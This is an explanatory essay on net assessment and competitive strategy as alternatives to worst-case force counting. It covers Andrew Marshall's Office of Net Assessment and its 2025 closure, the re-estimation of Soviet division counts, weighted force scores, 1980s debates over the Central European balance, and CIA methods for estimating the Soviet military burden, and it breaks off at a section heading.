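# Net assessment and competitive strategies as an alternative to worst-case force counting

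## Worst-case force counting and the Office of Net Assessment

Net assessment is a method for comparing two rival states over decades. Analysts examine how each side's forces and institutions work, the burden the rivalry places on each side, and how the rival itself judges the balance between them. The method took shape during the Cold War in a small Pentagon unit, the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), which first studied the Soviet Union and paid growing attention to China from the 1990s. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, wanted officials to diagnose a rivalry before anyone prescribed a policy, and thought the usual ways of judging a rival gave a poor diagnosis.

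### Counting forces and assuming the worst

Force counting means judging a rival by totals of weapons, units or other inputs such as money. Worst-case assessment means planning on the most dangerous capability or intention that the evidence does not rule out. The two often go together, because a planner can put worst-case figures into a count. Even an accurate count can mislead planners about who would win a war, while a worst-case assessment can correctly describe something the rival might do and still be a bad guide to what it is likely to do.

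A hypothetical case from *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) helps to distinguish force counting, worst-case planning and net assessment. A country called Green buys combat aircraft over a decade but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Its neighbour, Orange, is weaker in the air but stronger on land and at sea. An analyst in Orange who counts forces will list the new aircraft and report that Green is pulling ahead. A worst-case planner will also credit Green with the munitions, since nobody can prove that Green lacks them, and may assume that Green intends to attack. Skypek's net assessor asks instead whether Green's defence spending is rising, whether its air doctrine is shifting from defence to offence, and what advantages Orange holds elsewhere. Green's economy later grows quickly and it buys the munitions. The worst-case planner would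 have been right about the capability, but years too early, and would not have known what to watch for in the meantime.

The standard historical example is the fall of France in 1940. In 1966 Marshall cited the German attack as proof that "equality of forces and equipment does not lead to a stalemated outcome." The Allies had larger forces overall, as Skypek notes, but lost to an army that had worked out new ways of using its own. However, the Germans outnumbered the defenders in the sector where they made their main breakthrough, so a count of the forces there would have been informative. Skypek also cites data on wars from 1816 to 1980, in which the side with the larger forces usually won. Force counts do help in judging military power, and net assessors use them alongside other kinds of evidence.

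Defence planners have understandable reasons for falling back on counts and worst cases, the most obvious being uncertainty. Photographs can show tanks and missile silos but not training, morale or intentions. Sometimes even the hardware is hard to see. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 greatly reduced what the United States could learn about Soviet nuclear weapons by sampling the air for traces of tests, and Skypek describes how American analysts came to depend on technical extrapolation instead. Analysts who extrapolate must choose from a range of possible values, and the high end feels safer.

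Worst-case counting feels safer partly because a government taken by surprise will look for the people who failed to warn it, whereas a warning that comes to nothing seldom leads to an inquiry. Armed services also justify their spending by the threats they must meet, so a bigger threat supports a bigger budget request. People can respond to these pressures without being dishonest. Preparing for the worst can also be sensible where a single failure would be catastrophic, as in nuclear war. But a state can imagine more worst cases than it can afford to prepare for, and the approach offers little help in choosing between them.

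### What a net assessment is

Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who worked in Marshall's office, defines net assessment as "the appraisal of military balances." Stephen Rosen, another former member of the office, defines it as the study of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Skypek builds on both definitions, calling net assessment an approach to national security analysis that is "comparative, diagnostic, and forward-looking."

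An ordinary intelligence estimate describes the rival, while a net assessment compares the rival with one's own forces, programs and policies, including their weaknesses, because military power is meaningful only in relation to someone else's. Examining one's own side is harder than it sounds because, as Cohen observed, the American armed services have not always been keen to give a civilian office evidence that their forces are unready.

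In an April 1973 memorandum, Marshall wrote that net assessors should aim at "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions." He wanted them to answer four questions for senior officials: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what causes it. A worst-case assessment addresses at most the second question, by giving an upper limit on the problem's size, and provides almost no information about its direction or causes.

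Net assessment analysts study patterns of behaviour going back twenty years or more, according to a summary by USAID, the American foreign aid agency, of a 1990 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses. From these trends they build scenarios of how a balance might develop over the next twenty to twenty-five years, and test them in war games in which one team plays the United States and another plays the rival. Playing the rival is meant to guard against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons and measures the same way one does.

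Much of this work involves looking for asymmetries, which are lasting differences between rivals in strengths, costs, habits or aims. Orange's navy and Green's air force are asymmetries. A competitive strategy uses asymmetries by setting one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses, while allowing for the rival's responses. Orange might, for instance, build up its navy so that Green has to choose between buying munitions and defending its coast. Such a plan may also aim at cost imposition, which means acting so that the rival spends more on its response than the action cost. Net assessment is distinct from competitive strategy, and an official can accept a diagnosis while rejecting every strategy derived from it.

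### A method without a fixed procedure

When Skypek wrote, there were no textbooks on how to carry out a net assessment, only a few articles by former practitioners and the courses they taught, and people learned the work largely by apprenticeship. He calls net assessment a "malleable framework" with four pillars (trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios) and says an assessor can take them in any order. Marshall, who believed in 1972 that suitable methods did not yet exist, thought the most useful resource was "sustained hard intellectual effort."

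This freedom has a price. Two competent analysts could study the same rivalry, ask different questions and reach different conclusions, and an outsider would have no agreed procedure against which to check either of them. It helps to break the work into steps, even though practitioners do not always take them separately or in this order:

1. Choose the balance, meaning the relation between the two rivals' capabilities in one defined area, such as land war in Central Europe.
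2. Compare working forces, with their doctrine, training, logistics and leadership as well as their equipment.
3. Estimate what the rivalry costs each side, and above all the military burden on the rival, which is the share of its economic output that its military effort absorbs.
4. Learn how the rival sees the balance, including what it counts and what it fears.
5. Choose a strategy that uses the asymmetries found so far.
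6. Check the result against what the rival then does.

Marshall's 1973 guidelines do not extend to choosing a strategy. In practice, his own office found it hard to keep diagnosis separate from advice.

### The office under Marshall

The American government had tried something similar before. In January 1953, in the last days of the Truman administration, it set up a small group, later called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. Under President Eisenhower, the group worked out each year what a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union would look like, usually looking no more than two years ahead. In January 1956, Eisenhower recorded in his diary a finding by the group that the economy would collapse almost totally and about 65 percent of the population would need medical care that in most cases nobody could give. Skypek traces the group's end to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961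 to 1968, who argued in 1964 that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon.

By the start of the 1970s, President Nixon was dissatisfied with what the intelligence agencies, especially the CIA, told him about Soviet forces. A review by James Schlesinger in March 1971 found serious deficiencies in their analysis. That November, Nixon created a Net Assessment Group on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Marshall, an economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation research institute since 1949, came to lead it.

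The group made slow progress. The National Security Council's *Program for National Net Assessment*, a memorandum written as Schlesinger was taking over as head of the CIA, complained of bureaucratic obstacles and proposed giving up the Council's own net assessments if no organised effort began within a couple of months. The military also objected. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held that the idea was still ill-defined and that civilians should not be assessing military matters in any case. Marshall thought these obstacles could be overcome if the Secretary of Defense ran the work from his immediate office. Otherwise, he feared, it would get caught up in disputes over who was entitled to do what.

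Schlesinger, Marshall's friend and former RAND colleague, became secretary of defense in 1973. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts that he and Henry Kissinger then agreed to establish the office in the Pentagon. The Pentagon had issued a directive for a director of net assessment in December 1971, but Marshall was the first to hold the post. He was appointed in October 1973, and the Department of Defense's list of key officials (2026) dates his tenure from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015. His instructions were to send findings directly to the department's senior leaders, so that nobody lower down could block or soften them.

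The Office of the Secretary of Defense's memorandum *RMA Update* (1994) illustrates how the Office of Net Assessment worked after the Soviet Union collapsed. The office was testing the hypothesis that the next two or three decades would bring a "revolution in military affairs", a change in the character of warfare with a large gain in military capability. To do this, it was sponsoring historical studies of military innovation in the 1920s and 1930s and holding three-day meetings with each armed service. The memorandum acknowledges that the office's first assessment, from July 1992, was weak in several areas. It adds that some officers in the early 1920s already had a fairly clear picture of what tanks and bombers could do, whereas nobody in 1994 could describe where the new changes would end.

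The office had also begun to advise as well as diagnose, by chairing a task force on which programs and activities would foster innovation. It went further in the early 2000s, when Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, relied on Marshall to develop ways of fighting based on speed and precision weapons. More recently the office championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for war with China that would open with strikes by stealthy bombers and submarines on Chinese long-range radar, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

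A staff of about a dozen civilians and officers produced all this. The office cost between $10 million and $20 million a year, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, against a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion. Over the decades it conducted thousands of war games, often with the services or think tanks. Many of its products were highly classified, and some, Cohen wrote in 2019, "went to only one or two consumers." Secrecy may have let the office be frank about American weaknesses, but it also means outsiders have had to judge the office by a limited number of declassified papers and the recollections of people who worked there, most of whom admired Marshall.

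### Closure and partial return

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the office. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* reported that civilian staff would move to other "mission critical" Pentagon posts, officers would return to their services, and the Pentagon would terminate the office's contracts. Hegseth also gave the deputy secretary thirty days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with the secretary's priorities. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer who had succeeded Marshall in 2015, was out of the post the same day.

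Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, explained the decision only briefly, saying that it would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" and maintain accountability and efficiency. He did not explain how the new office would differ from the old. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, had been more specific in a letter to Hegseth on 7 February, which accused the office of wasting money and failing to perform its mission. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and for a decade of its contracts. These requests were reasonable, since hardly anyone could see the office's output. Other critics complained that it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant ones, and some had long accused it of exaggerating threats.

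Several commentators suspected political motives. In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), Yang Zi, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that supporters of President Trump had long portrayed the office as hostile to him, and that the day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused it of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax." Yang took this as confirmation that politics had at least partly driven the decision. The post shows that the department's leadership held a political grievance against the office, but it is harder to tell how much that grievance mattered compared with the complaints about waste. The Hill's opinion piece *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) went further than the evidence in calling the closure simply "vendetta-driven."

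The office's defenders argued that Hegseth had chosen a bad time to close it. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, said the period looked "a lot like the Cold War" and that the department was giving up an office that had helped its leaders through that conflict. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, called the closure "shortsighted." In the article that CNAS carried, Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of the office's staff, wrote that the office had recognized in the 1990s, when few others in Washington did, that China intended to build the means to overturn the American-led order. Yang expected the United States to misjudge Chinese intentions more often without the office.

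Some of these witnesses had an interest in the matter. Krepinevich had worked for Marshall, and Mahnken leads a defence think tank in Washington, the kind of organisation Breaking Defense expected the cancelled contracts to hurt. They may still be right, but the China example, though serious, is a single success that an admirer picked out afterwards. A fair test would also include the forecasts that failed.

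The office later returned with a reduced budget, according to the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment." The office's formal standing in 2026 is less clear. In August of that year, the Department of Defense still listed the office and the director's post as disestablished, with Baker as the last director and no mention of a restoration. The list may be out of date, or the head of the downgraded office may be too junior to count as a key official, since the old director had advised the secretary and deputy secretary directly.

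## Choosing what to compare, and comparing more than numbers

A net assessor has to decide which part of a rivalry to examine before collecting any figures. Skypek distinguishes geographical assessments, which cover a region such as Northeast Asia, from functional ones, which cover a kind of force, such as naval or nuclear. During the Cold War, American assessors gave particular attention to one functional assessment, the nuclear balance with the Soviet Union, and one geographical assessment, the conventional balance in Central Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

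The choice of what to compare matters because the same forces can be decisive in one place and irrelevant in another. In *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty*, Cordesman imagined a Norwegian depth charge setting off a naval clash off the North Cape, and a riot in East Germany or a misfired missile starting a war in Central Europe. Tank divisions would hardly matter in the naval clash. Cordesman added that even within a single balance, much depends on warning and politics.

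### A competition without an end date

The assessor also has to decide how many years to cover. Marshall came to this question in 1968, when he succeeded Schlesinger as director of strategic studies at RAND and wanted a framework for the research there. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990) recounts that Marshall drew on studies of organisational behaviour and on Harvard Business School's work on business strategy. The resulting report for the US Air Force, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, appeared in April 1972. Marshall saw the United States and the Soviet Union as engaged in an essentially endless military, economic and political competition, in which both had limited resources. He thought that before buying a weapon, the Pentagon should ask what strategy suited that part of the competition.

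Marshall expected the nuclear arms competition to continue whatever the two governments agreed in the arms control talks then under way. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of the report's summary, also records his doubts about the popular picture of an arms race in which each side responds closely to the other's forces. He thought the more serious classified studies showed a slower and more complicated interaction. If so, an analyst who compares only this year's forces will miss most of that interaction. He also thought the United States could no longer afford to lead in every technology it considered important, and should work out where it could let the Soviets go first.

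By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the size of its strategic forces, but American planners were still using methods from the years when the United States was far ahead. In the report, Marshall objected to worst-case planning because planners with a fixed budget who spend freely on protection against unlikely dangers soon run short of money for likelier ones. He suggested Bayesian methods, in which an analyst assigns a probability to each danger and revises it as evidence arrives. He expected these methods to lead to prudent plans instead of excessively cautious ones.

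There were cheaper ways to allow for the worst. Alain Enthoven, an economist who advised McNamara at the Pentagon in the 1960s, described one in a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*. McNamara's staff planned forces for the most probable threats and drew up separate plans in case the threat proved greater. In the early 1960s McNamara approved an extra factory for Minuteman nuclear missiles that he expected never to use. It would have saved time if the Soviets had built more than predicted, and it cost much less than building the missiles immediately.

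An official could use Marshall's framework to defend a new missile as well as to reject an expensive precaution, and Marshall himself was not arguing for a smaller arsenal. He promised the Air Force that, among other benefits, the framework would help it answer critics who opposed particular weapons for the sake of a stable arms race. He also thought it was poor competition to forgo weapons that could destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos, in the hope that the Soviets would cut back their own.

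Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, described one school of researchers that borrowed from business planning, as Marshall had, and another that relied on microeconomics, especially game theory.

Marshall himself doubted, in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), that anyone could effectively forecast a rival's forces more than about four or five years ahead, which is a problem for anyone trying to look decades ahead. In the short run, most of a military budget goes to programs already under way, so next year's forces look much like this year's. Further out, the forces depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

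In a twenty-year study, an assessor therefore has to look for things that change slowly instead of listing future weapons. Marshall thought the most useful of these was how a military bureaucracy makes decisions. He and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had reconstructed the growth of Soviet forces from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s and concluded that the usual explanations, which deduced Soviet purchases from Soviet doctrine, were substantially wrong. Soviet military journals contained hardly any debate about doctrine under Stalin, yet almost all the revolutionary programs began then, including atomic weapons and missiles. Debate was much livelier in the mid-1950s, but the forces changed very little.

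Marshall preferred to treat a country's forces as the outcome of competition inside its military. When a Soviet tank marshal argued against spending on rockets, he was probably speaking for the tank forces. Players in a RAND planning game, who had no such bureaucracy to deal with, designed forces that were far too efficient and retired old weapons faster than real governments do. An analyst who assumes a rival is that efficient is assuming the worst case, which is easy to overlook because the figures need not be exaggerated.

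### Why totals do not measure power

In his 1966 paper, Marshall also called tables of men and weapons "an evasion of the problem" of estimating military power, because they don't show whether one country's forces could deal with another's in a particular war. That depends heavily on distance, bases and supplies.

In one study that interested him, analysts tried to measure the effect of distance by marking on a map of Asia how far the United States and China could each support a given number of units with the transport available. Even in difficult areas such as the northern borders of India, the point at which the two countries were equal lay well inside the continent. Many people had assumed otherwise, and counting Chinese and American divisions could not have corrected them.

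It may not be possible to rank countries consistently by military power. Country A might defeat B at sea, and B might defeat C on land, while A has no means of reaching C. The combined power of an alliance is even harder to measure, because its members train differently and may want different things from a war. Marshall thought predicting how an alliance would behave was far beyond what analysts could do.

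The military's own estimates often came from planning exercises, in which officers worked out what one side would need to reach its goals and added a margin of safety. The margin is sensible in a plan, but it makes the enemy look stronger than the evidence warrants if someone later treats the requirement as a measure of the enemy's power.

Most calculations also assume that both sides will use their forces equally well. Marshall wanted estimates that allowed for "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning", but he had no method for producing them. He considered the cost-effectiveness studies of McNamara's Pentagon the most sophisticated attempts because analysts worked through the outcomes of specific wars, though someone still had to decide how much weight to give each possible war.

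Planners who count forces can avoid these judgements. Marshall observed that when an opponent bought bombers, American planners tended to buy more bombers instead of more air defences. Arms control negotiators had the same habit. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, the Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces in Central Europe. Each side tried to convince the other that it had misunderstood modern war. Marshall thought the West could at least have offered to let the Soviets monitor Western armies in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. He believed nobody proposed this because negotiators assumed an agreement had to be symmetrical.

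### The 175 Soviet divisions

The best-known correction of a force count concerned the Soviet army. In the 1950s Western governments commonly credited it with 175 divisions, and many people concluded that NATO could stop it only with nuclear weapons. Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith describe the re-examination of that figure in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* Bird and Bird reprint part of Enthoven's account in *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*. They note that the intelligence branches of the armed services were the main contributors to national estimates on military subjects from 1955 to 1961. The services therefore had a large part in measuring the threat that justified their own budgets.

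By 1962 the intelligence agencies were giving a more specific estimate of 80 combat-ready Soviet divisions, rising to 100 within thirty days of mobilisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were using a more alarming estimate of 132 divisions in Eastern Europe ninety days after mobilisation. McNamara objected in a letter to John McCone, the director of the CIA, that both estimates were far too high (Department of Defense, 1963).

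The US Army got 16 divisions out of nearly a million men, or roughly 60,000 men per division, counting everybody outside the divisions. The intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets got 80 divisions from 2 million men, or 25,000 per division. At the American rate, 2 million men would have supported about 32 divisions. Comparing spending led to a similar result. The United States was spending $3.3 billion a year to equip 22 divisions, about $150 million each, so equipping 100 Soviet divisions on the American scale would have cost $15 billion a year. McNamara doubted that the Soviets could be spending more than a third of that, which would have equipped 33 American-style divisions.

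The Soviet Union certainly had more than 33 divisions, but McNamara argued that a typical Soviet division could hardly be comparable to an American one. Either many Soviet divisions had few men and little modern equipment, or the Soviets had found a way to run an army far more cheaply.

McNamara asked for the new study partly because he wanted NATO to be able to resist an attack without nuclear weapons. He complained that inflated estimates made the allies despair of ever having adequate conventional forces. A lower count would help his case, so it matters that he asked the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to do the study, although he offered them help from his own staff.

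The first results appeared that August in CIA and DIA's *A Study of the Soviet Ground Forces* (1963). A joint panel concluded with high confidence that the Soviet army had between 115 and 135 divisions, though it could not rule out as few as 100 or as many as 150. Some were combat divisions, with all or nearly all of their wartime personnel. Others were reduced divisions, which had about 70 percent of their wartime personnel and which the army could fill quickly. The rest were cadre divisions, which had most of their officers and sergeants but few other soldiers and would have to wait for reservists.

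The panel did not have enough evidence to tell how many divisions belonged in each category, so it looked for combinations that would fit Soviet doctrine and an army of about 1.8 to 2.1 million men. The combinations it considered reasonable had 58 to 75 combat divisions, 25 to 35 reduced ones and 15 to 45 cadres.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much manning matters. If 58 of 125 divisions are at full strength, 35 are at 70 percent, and 32 are cadres with a fifth of their wartime personnel, together they have as many men as 89 full divisions (58 + 24.5 + 6.4), or about half of the original 175. This leaves out equipment and the difference in size between Soviet and American divisions.

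Analysts became more confident over the next two years. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1965 gives about 108 divisions able to take part in the opening operations of a war, plus 31 cadre divisions at about 20 percent of full strength. The 108 had virtually all of their equipment, and their manning ranged from at least 90 percent in Eastern Europe to about 60 percent in the Soviet interior. CIA and DIA's *Soviet Capabilities to Reinforce in Central Europe* (1968) preliminarily found that the Soviets intended their tank and motorised rifle divisions to operate with substantially lower levels of equipment, so a division that looked poorly equipped might have had everything it was supposed to have.

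When Enthoven's analysts compared men, tanks and guns instead of divisions, NATO and the Warsaw Pact came out approximately equal on the ground. In the American Heritage interview, he blamed the earlier overestimate of Warsaw Pact strength partly on the military's habit of counting units and partly on the belief that it is safest to overestimate an enemy. He thought the overestimate had been dangerous. In his view, allies who believed they were hopelessly outnumbered saw no point in improving their conventional forces, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could be more belligerent in 1961 because he sensed that the Americans felt weak. The claim about Khrushchev is speculative. The claim about the allies matches McNamara's complaint of 1963, but Enthoven worked for McNamara, so their accounts are hardly independent.

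The lower figures could mislead too. The finding of rough equality in men and weapons was also a count, with all the limits Marshall had described. The cadre divisions were also a serious part of Soviet planning. According to the 1963 panel, the Soviets considered it "economically impossible" for any country to maintain its full wartime forces in peacetime, so they relied on mobilisation, as they had in 1941, when their army grew from about 250 divisions to 400 within three months of the German invasion. An analyst who ignored the cadres might have judged the first weeks of a war correctly but badly underestimated Soviet strength by the third month. The panel also left open whether American and Soviet divisions of the same type were equally capable, a question it thought would take a "net evaluation" involving military operations staffs.

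How fully its divisions were manned affected what the Warsaw Pact could plan to do. In a 1968 memorandum reproduced by Bird and Bird, the CIA explained that an earlier Soviet plan for Central Europe had required highly ready divisions from the western Soviet Union. Cuts in the early 1960s had probably made this infeasible, and the revised plan gave the opening attacks to forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Yet CIA (1972) analysts, who used overhead photographs to judge manning in the Soviets' western divisions, found that every Czechoslovak and Polish division was also significantly below its war strength. The Pact would have had to mobilise to fill these divisions, which could have given NATO some warning.

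By then the total had risen again. CIA (1969) analysts counted at least 157 Soviet divisions, which was closer to 175. Soviet ground forces had grown mainly because of a build-up along the Chinese border, where about 30 divisions now stood. Another 31 were in Eastern Europe. Anyone who judged the balance in Central Europe by the Soviet total could have mistaken the build-up against China for a growing threat to NATO.

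### Weighted scores

Analysts who accept that divisions differ can try to put them on a common scale. American analysts often used the armoured division equivalent. To calculate it, they gave each type of weapon points for its quality and its importance in battle, added up the points for a division, and divided the total by that of a standard American armoured division. Soviet officers had their own coefficients, which Perventsev and Sokolov (1976) derived in *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units* from a model battle between Soviet and enemy divisions.

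The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Standard division | Rival division |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 × 10 = 3,000 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 150 × 4 = 600 |
| Artillery pieces | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 130 × 10 = 1,300 |
| Total points | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Armoured division equivalents | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If ten rival divisions face six standard ones, a simple count gives the rival an advantage of 1.7 to 1. With weighted scores, the comparison is 7 against 6, or about 1.2 to 1. If another analyst considers artillery twice as important and gives each gun 20 points, the standard division's total becomes 6,000 and the rival's 4,800. Each rival division is then worth 0.8 of a standard one, and the rival's overall advantage rises to 1.3 to 1, although neither side's forces have changed. Readiness can matter more than either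 set of weights. If four of the ten rival divisions are cadres that need a month to reach full strength, the rival starts the war as the weaker side, with 4.2 against 6 on the original weights.

The method improves on counting divisions, and other analysts can see each weight and try a different one. But the score covers only equipment. A division whose crews have barely trained together gets the same score as an experienced one, and a tank counts for as many points in a forest as on a plain. The score also stays the same if ammunition fails to arrive, headquarters loses contact with its units, or an attack catches the division in its barracks. Analysts can multiply the score to allow for some of these things, but they usually have less evidence for the multiplier than for the weapons.

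### The European balance in the 1980s

By the 1980s, scholars and officials were arguing about whether NATO could hold Central Europe without nuclear weapons. A Pentagon task force on competitive strategies also took up the question in 1987. The scholars understood the faults of simple counts but still disagreed about how to assess the balance and what it implied.

In 1982 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that the Soviets could not win quickly in Central Europe. He compared the two sides by weighted scores and considered how many forces each could fit along the likely routes into West Germany. He also relied on a rule of thumb, which Marshall had mentioned in 1966, that an attacker needs a local advantage of about three to one. The Pact's overall advantage was well below that. Mearsheimer thought that if NATO mobilised promptly, it could prevent the Pact from building up a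 large enough advantage at any one point.

A modest overall lead can become a large local one. On a front with ten sectors, for example, 18 attacking units might face 12 defending ones, a lead of 1.5 to 1. The defender puts one unit in each sector and keeps two in reserve. If the attacker leaves one unit in each of nine sectors, it can send the other nine against the tenth, where it outnumbers the defender nine to one. If both reserve units get there in time, the ratio falls to three to one. If the terrain also has room for only six attacking units at once, it falls to two to one. The defence depends on how soon the defender recognises the main attack and how quickly it can move its reserves.

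In the mid-1980s, Barry Posen modelled how the fighting might develop over time. He had to estimate the losses the Warsaw Pact would accept, the number of attackers lost for each defender lost, the speed of the advance, and the extra forces NATO would need as the front grew longer. Posen objected to comparisons that left out NATO's heavier investment in supply, command and other support. He concluded that NATO had a reasonable chance of preventing a breakthrough.

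The result of such a model can depend heavily on how fast each side destroys the other. Suppose the nine attacking units in the example meet three defending ones. If the attacker loses three units for each one it destroys, both sides run out together, but if it loses two, it has three left when the last defender is destroyed.

Joshua Epstein rejected the three-to-one rule. He argued that a ratio describes a single moment, whereas commanders adapt as their losses mount. A defender may give up ground to save its forces, for instance, and an attacker may slow down. Epstein built these reactions into a simulation. Like Mearsheimer, he judged that NATO could plausibly hold, but the two disagreed about how to calculate its prospects.

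Eliot Cohen, who had worked in Marshall's office, thought the optimists had still not moved far enough from counting. Skypek cites his 1988 critique of Posen, Mearsheimer and others when he warns against relying too much on the size and structure of forces. Cohen wanted analysts to pay more attention to Soviet doctrine, surprise and the difficulty of getting NATO's governments to act together. These factors made the threat seem larger to him and left him less hopeful about the outcome, whereas Enthoven had found the threat smaller after looking beyond the number of divisions.

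Much of the disagreement was about warning time. In February 1985 DIA analysts counted 104 Pact divisions in the theatre facing Central Europe. They set aside 4 for airborne and amphibious operations and 17 as likely reserves, which left 83 for the main offensive. They estimated that the Soviets could prepare the forces they needed in about two weeks, including time to bring up those that were not ready. Two weeks might be enough for NATO if its governments mobilised at the first signs, but not if they took ten days to decide.

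British officials feared such a delay, according to an account in Military Strategy Magazine. They worried that the Pact could prepare a full-scale attack in 15 days or less, with much of the preparation unnoticed, while political caution and Soviet distractions held up NATO's mobilisation. Roger Facer, a former senior official in the Ministry of Defence, warned of a "quick strike with a limited objective", for which NATO's plans included no conventional response. The Soviets could have seized some territory this way without defeating NATO's armies, so NATO might have been in serious trouble even if Mearsheimer was right about a full-scale campaign.

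Pessimists could be as vague about their assumptions as optimists. Thomson (1988), who concluded in the RAND paper *An Unfavorable Situation* that the balance was unfavorable, complained that people too often declared it better than others thought, a claim he called "analytically without content". He tried to lay out the features of the balance on which his own view depended. Better figures for tanks and divisions would have helped him and other analysts only so much, because they also had to judge how soon NATO would react, how many attackers could fit into one sector, what losses each side would suffer and whether the alliance would hold together, and no war in Central Europe ever tested their answers.

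## Estimating what the rivalry costs the rival

Even a careful comparison of forces shows only what a rival has already bought, not how hard it had to strain to buy it or how long it can keep buying. Two countries with identical armies are in very different positions if one spends 5 percent of its output on its army and the other spends 20 percent.

Schlesinger was interested in this question well before he ran the Pentagon. In a 1960 book, written while he was an economics professor, he accused American intelligence of "drastically underestimating" the Soviet defence burden, according to *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024). By 1963 he suspected the Soviets might be spending more than they could sustain. Marshall later recalled that Schlesinger arrived at RAND believing the aim was to outlast the Soviets and encourage them to spend on things that threatened the United States less.

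At the start of the 1970s, official figures gave little support to this hope. Schutte recounts in *Casting Net Assessment* (2012) that CIA analysis suggested the Soviet defence budget was rising but its burden on the economy was not. If that continued, the Soviets would pull away from the United States. An analyst could therefore count every Soviet missile correctly and still misjudge who was winning because the estimate of the burden was wrong.

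### The calculation

A country's military burden is its military spending divided by its national output. Suppose an analyst estimates that a country produces 100 units of goods and services a year and spends 15 on its military, a burden of 15 percent. If the analyst then finds another 5 units of military spending hidden in civilian accounts, the burden is 20 percent. If instead the spending figure was right but the economy produces only 70 units, the burden is 15 out of 70, or about 21 percent. If both figures were wrong, the burden is 20 out of 70, or about 29 percent, so two moderate errors together nearly double the estimate.

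The analyst also has to decide what to count. The Soviet leadership built a vast network of underground command centres, which Balzer reports cost 1 to 2 percent of national output. An analyst who counted only soldiers and weapons would miss this spending.

CIA analysts estimated what Soviet forces would cost at American prices, in dollars, and what they cost the Soviet economy, in rubles. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* puts the dollar cost for 1974 at about $93 billion, 20 percent more than the United States spent. The dollar estimate is useful for comparing the size of the two efforts, but it reveals little about the burden on the Soviet economy, because the Soviets did not pay American prices.

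Pricing in dollars also tends to exaggerate the Soviet effort. It counts a Soviet conscript at an American soldier's wage, although the Soviets used so many conscripts partly because their pay was low. Late in Brezhnev's rule, CIA analysts calculated that the Soviet effort cost 50 percent more than the American one in dollars, but only 30 percent more in rubles.

### How the CIA built its estimate

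The Soviet government's published defence budget was useless for estimating its military spending. Throughout the 1970s and early 1980s the published figure stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year, which in 1980 was 2.8 percent of gross national product. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence*, calls it "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials, Masliukov and Glubokov, later explained that the government had moved the cost of buying and developing weapons into the budget for the civilian economy.

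CIA analysts ignored the official figure and used what they called building blocks. They estimated how many missiles, aircraft, soldiers and other items the Soviets bought or maintained each year, multiplied each quantity by a price, and added up the results. Using prices allowed them to combine very different things. The analysts explained that a better weapon usually costs more, so the total reflects quality as well as quantity. They used ruble prices where they knew them, and otherwise estimated dollar prices and converted them to rubles.

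CIA analysts also had to estimate Soviet GNP. Noren, a former CIA economist, writes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that they pieced it together from statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers. They measured its growth by estimating the output of industry, agriculture and other sectors separately.

An early estimate appears in the CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director. It put Soviet military and space spending that year at 20.4 billion rubles, equivalent to about $56 billion. The United States spent roughly the same amount, excluding the Vietnam War, but the Soviet economy was less than half the size of the American one.

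Ruble prices were the weakest part of the method.

### The revision of 1976

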